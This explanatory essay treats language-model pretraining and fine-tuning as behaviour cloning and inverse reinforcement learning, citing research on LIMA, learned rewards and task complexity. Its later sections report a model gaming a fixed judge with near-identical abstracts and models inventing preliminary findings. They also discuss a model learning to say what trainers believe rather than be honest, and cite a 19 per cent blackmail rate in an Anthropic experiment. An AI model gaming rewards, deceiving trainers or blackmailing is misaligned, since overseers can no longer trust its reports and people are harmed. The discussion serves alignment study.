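Pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training, is behaviour cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the text. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) uses the answer "The color of the sky is blue" as an example. When the model has only the question, the right action is "The", and once "The" is added, the right action is "color". The answer supplies seven state-action pairs, and any passage from a book or website can be split the same way. Training lowers the log loss on these pairs, as it does for a cloned driving policy. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) tested this kind of cloning on simple text and found that the text's length made little difference to performance.

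The text in a pretraining dataset comes from a huge number of experts, who disagree with each other and write for different reasons. The model has to predict what all of them write, so it learns to continue a cruel letter as well as a kind one.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens. According to Potter, the largest models now train on tens of trillions. At three quarters of a word per token, 10 trillion tokens is 7.5 trillion words. Typing that many words at 40 words a minute would take about 3 billion hours, about 7,000 times the length of the recordings of people and robots that NVIDIA used for GR00T 2.

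### Counting the text and counting the sentence

The data behind one objective has a shared part and a separate part:

data per objective = F/K + m.

F is the amount of data that trained the system, K is the number of objectives that use it, and m is the extra data each new objective needs. For the van's instruction, m is about a dozen tokens. If F is 10 trillion tokens and people give the model a billion different instructions, each instruction's share of the pretraining data is 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words. That share would stay larger than the instruction until K reached about 800 billion.

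Whether to include F in the count depends on the question. A delivery firm choosing how to instruct its van next week should count only m, because the language model exists whether or not the firm uses it. Someone asking whether language is inherently a more efficient way to teach a machine has to include F as well.

One reply to the objection is that the text already existed, so developers had to collect and process it but didn't have to pay for 3 billion hours of typing. The same text also serves translation, programming and route planning. But robot developers now spread their costs over many tasks too, as NVIDIA does with GR00T 2, although companies had to make many of the recordings specifically for training.

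Comparing a pretrained language model with a robot that learns from nothing is misleading. When both are pretrained, the language model needs a sentence and GR00T 2 needs five short demonstrations. Language loses this advantage without pretraining. Yu, Goodman and Mu's networks played 128,000 games to develop a useful set of symbols, whereas the ACT policy learned its ball task from 100 demonstrations, with only its image encoder trained beforehand. These tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that language needs so little data because of what the listener already knows.

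### A thousand written answers

A pretrained model continues text rather than following instructions, so it may continue a question with more questions. Developers usually correct this by *supervised fine-tuning*, which continues the behaviour cloning on a much smaller set of prompts with good answers. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations, then trained the model further on people's comparisons of its answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

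A year later, "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" described a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any comparisons. The examples contained about 750,000 tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion in pretraining. The paper proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style of answer to give.

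Later work has used even fewer examples for harder tasks. *LIMI* (2025) reports that training on 78 demonstrations of programming and research work raised a model's score on AgencyBench, a test of extended tasks, to 73.5 per cent, well above the scores of models trained on up to 128 times as much data. A demonstration can be much longer than a LIMA answer, so the number of examples understates the amount of data. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) adds that a few good demonstrations can bring out the ability to work as a software agent, provided the model has already learned to understand code and use tools.

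Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, found a way to measure the extra information in bits. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. They then ask how short the program can be if it can use a pretrained model. This program contains whatever adapts the model to the task, such as a compressed prompt, training examples or a few new parameters. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model already contains about the task.

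On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2 per cent. A smaller model from the same family reached 67.6 per cent with pretraining but never scored above 1.1 per cent without it, however long the program was.

The length of these short programs understates the work of adapting a model because it doesn't include the work of finding them. The team tried many settings and kept the best results. Critics of the hypothesis have also found that performance often continues to improve well beyond the first few examples, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept. One pretrained model needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score in mathematics. After the developers trained the models further, programs longer than about a kilobyte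 made little difference, though that training had included practice material for the same tests.

A small amount of data can still teach a model a new objective. Choosing one rule out of 256 takes eight bits, so 4,358 bits are more than enough to specify an objective that nobody has ever stated, if the model already has the concepts that make up the objective. New knowledge is harder to add. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's style, and that training it on new facts at this stage makes it invent more. These experiments all concern tasks such as mathematics, translation and programming, and a model's values may be harder to adjust.

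### Learning a reward from written answers

Inverse reinforcement learning can use the same written answers to learn a reward. Sun and van der Schaar's method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the demonstrations.
2. Collect answers from the model as it was before fine-tuning and as it is afterwards.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart. If it gives an answer probability D of coming from the fine-tuned model, the reward is ln(D/(1 − D)).
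4. For each new prompt, generate several answers and return the one with the highest reward.

An answer with D = 80 per cent has a reward of ln 4, or 1.39, and one with D = 50 per cent has a reward of 0. Nobody has to compare answers or write down what makes them good. Training the classifier on the demonstrations themselves would be simpler, but it did worse in tests. GPT-4 had written the demonstrations, so the classifier could have learned to recognise GPT-4's phrasing instead of the quality of its answers.

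On a set of prompts about helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the answers chosen by the learned reward in 93 per cent of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 3 per cent. On prompts that tested harmlessness, the figures were 68 and 18 per cent. The learned reward did about as well as one trained on people's comparisons. The test favoured the learned reward over plain fine-tuning, though, because the program could choose from many answers and GPT-4 was judging how well models had learned from its own demonstrations.

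Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the fine-tuning itself. Plain fine-tuning scores each token separately, while their method also takes account of what follows. For each token a, the loss is

−log π(a | s) + λ[log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′)]²,

where v(s) is the estimated value of the text so far and s′ is the text with the new token added. The term in square brackets is the reward that the model implicitly gives the token. If λ is zero, only the log loss remains, which is plain fine-tuning.

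The method improved scores slightly in summarising, mathematics and translation, and gave noticeably more varied answers. The model did not have to generate new text during training, and each update took between 4 and 44 per cent longer. With the smallest sets of summaries, performance fell under plain fine-tuning, which began to overfit, but not under the new method. In a version that also trained on some of the model's own answers, the learned rewards had a rank correlation of up to 0.65 with a standard measure of summary quality. In mathematics, where answers were judged only on the final number, the correlation was 0.17.

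The contrast between fine-tuning and IRL is less sharp than these results suggest. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Imitation: Recovering Dense Rewards from Demonstrations* that plain fine-tuning is itself a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. In their analysis,

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

so a fine-tuned model's log-probabilities are a reward plus potential shaping, the same kind of change that could make a van seem to enjoy passing schools. To get a usable reward, they subtracted the log-probabilities of a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. In a problem about overtime pay, they changed a correct 1.2 to 2.2, and the reward fell at the wrong digit. Training on this reward improved all four models they tried, without any new demonstrations.

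### When a reward helps more than copying

A reward calculated from demonstrations can't contain more information than the demonstrations. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examined why learning a reward first often works better anyway. They proved that under ideal conditions, with equally flexible rewards and policies, the extra step makes no difference. Their preferred explanation is that many answers are easier to check than to produce. A few successful routes through a maze can show that reaching the exit is good and hitting walls is bad, but a policy must specify which way to turn at every junction. Learning a simple reward first limits the search to policies that do well under some simple reward.

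The experiments used people's comparisons of summaries, not demonstrations. A reward model much smaller than the summarizer picked the best summary about as well as one the same size as the summarizer. This result fits the explanation but covers only one task.

Two newer papers test the idea on demonstrations that give only final answers. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained a critic to compare the expert's answer with the model's and pick the expert's, or declare a tie. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, used a judge that takes one answer at a time and estimates the chance that it came from the reference set. In both methods, the model and its critic or judge train together, as in GAIL. The table gives scores in per cent, and the last column gives the scores from training with a program that checks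 whether each answer is correct.

| Task | Source | Fine-tuning on answers | Learned reward | Exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | Bou and colleagues | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Reaching a target number, written as code | Bou and colleagues | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Working out chemical formulas | Bou and colleagues | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |
| Making 24 from four numbers | Cai and colleagues | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
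| General mathematics | Cai and colleagues | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poems preferred to the expert's | Cai and colleagues | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

Fine-tuning on bare answers trains a model to give the product of two large numbers immediately, which is very hard. With a learned reward, the model can write out its working first, and training reinforces any working that leads to a convincing answer. In the task of making 24, the model learned to try combinations and backtrack when a result was too high. Its score rose from 33.1 per cent with up to 256 tokens of working to 61.3 per cent with up to 4,096, while the fine-tuned model's score didn't change. Chemical formulas are the exception in the table, and Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning may matter less for them.

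A learned reward makes better use of the same answers but takes much more computation. On the coding task, Bou and colleagues' method scored 71.8 per cent with a judge of 1.7 billion parameters. To outperform the exact checker, it had to use a judge of 32 billion parameters, trained alongside the model for 4,000 steps.

They also compared learning from examples with using a written description. They trained a model to write abstracts of biomedical papers from a prompt that didn't mention biomedicine. A judge that learned from real abstracts steered the model to the right subject while keeping its abstracts varied. A fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead received a sentence naming the subject and a real abstract for comparison. The model learned to satisfy this judge without learning the subject, and 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. A written description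 can fail as a reward if the judge applying it can't adapt when the model finds a weakness.

Even an adaptive judge rewards only resemblance to the examples. In another experiment, a model had to write the abstract of a grant proposal from its title. Biomedical researchers who saw a real abstract beside the model's mistook the real one for the generated one 55 per cent of the time, slightly more often than chance. The later abstracts often cited preliminary findings, which the model must have invented because it had only the title.

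### Knowing what people want and acting on it

A model that can write a convincing grant abstract has learned a lot about what reviewers value, but that doesn't mean it will try to report findings truthfully. Someone could test what a model has learned about a driver's values by asking which of two routes the driver would prefer, then test whether it acts on those values by letting it choose the route when nobody has mentioned the driver's wishes. Text can teach a model to pass the first test, because predicting what people write requires predicting what they approve of and complain about. Passing the second depends on further training, because a pretrained model also learns to predict people who ignore the driver.

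The knowledge probably makes this training easier. Human writing is full of remarks about which wishes are reasonable and which acts were mistakes, so a model trained on it should assign a very low probability to Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite driver, who wants never to arrive and always chooses badly. No collection of recorded drives could provide this starting point, although it still depends on writers being mostly sincere. If a model already has a concept of honesty, training only has to connect its behaviour to that concept, which may take few examples.

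A counterargument is that the same knowledge of what people value also makes unwanted objectives easier to learn. Suppose a trainer rewards every answer that seems honest. "Be honest" and "say what the trainer will believe" lead to the same answers as long as the trainer catches every lie. A model that has learned little about people might be unable to follow the second rule, but one that can predict the trainer's reactions well can follow either. As with the dashboard light, more examples help only if they include cases where the two rules lead to different answers, but here those are the cases in which the trainer is fooled.

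Anthropic's experiments offer some support for both sides. The model that Kutasov and colleagues trained on constitution documents and stories could hardly have applied those principles to blackmail without already understanding much about them. But its blackmail rate was still 19 per cent, which is high for a model trained on the rules. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the stories showed AIs acting on good values as well as describing those values.
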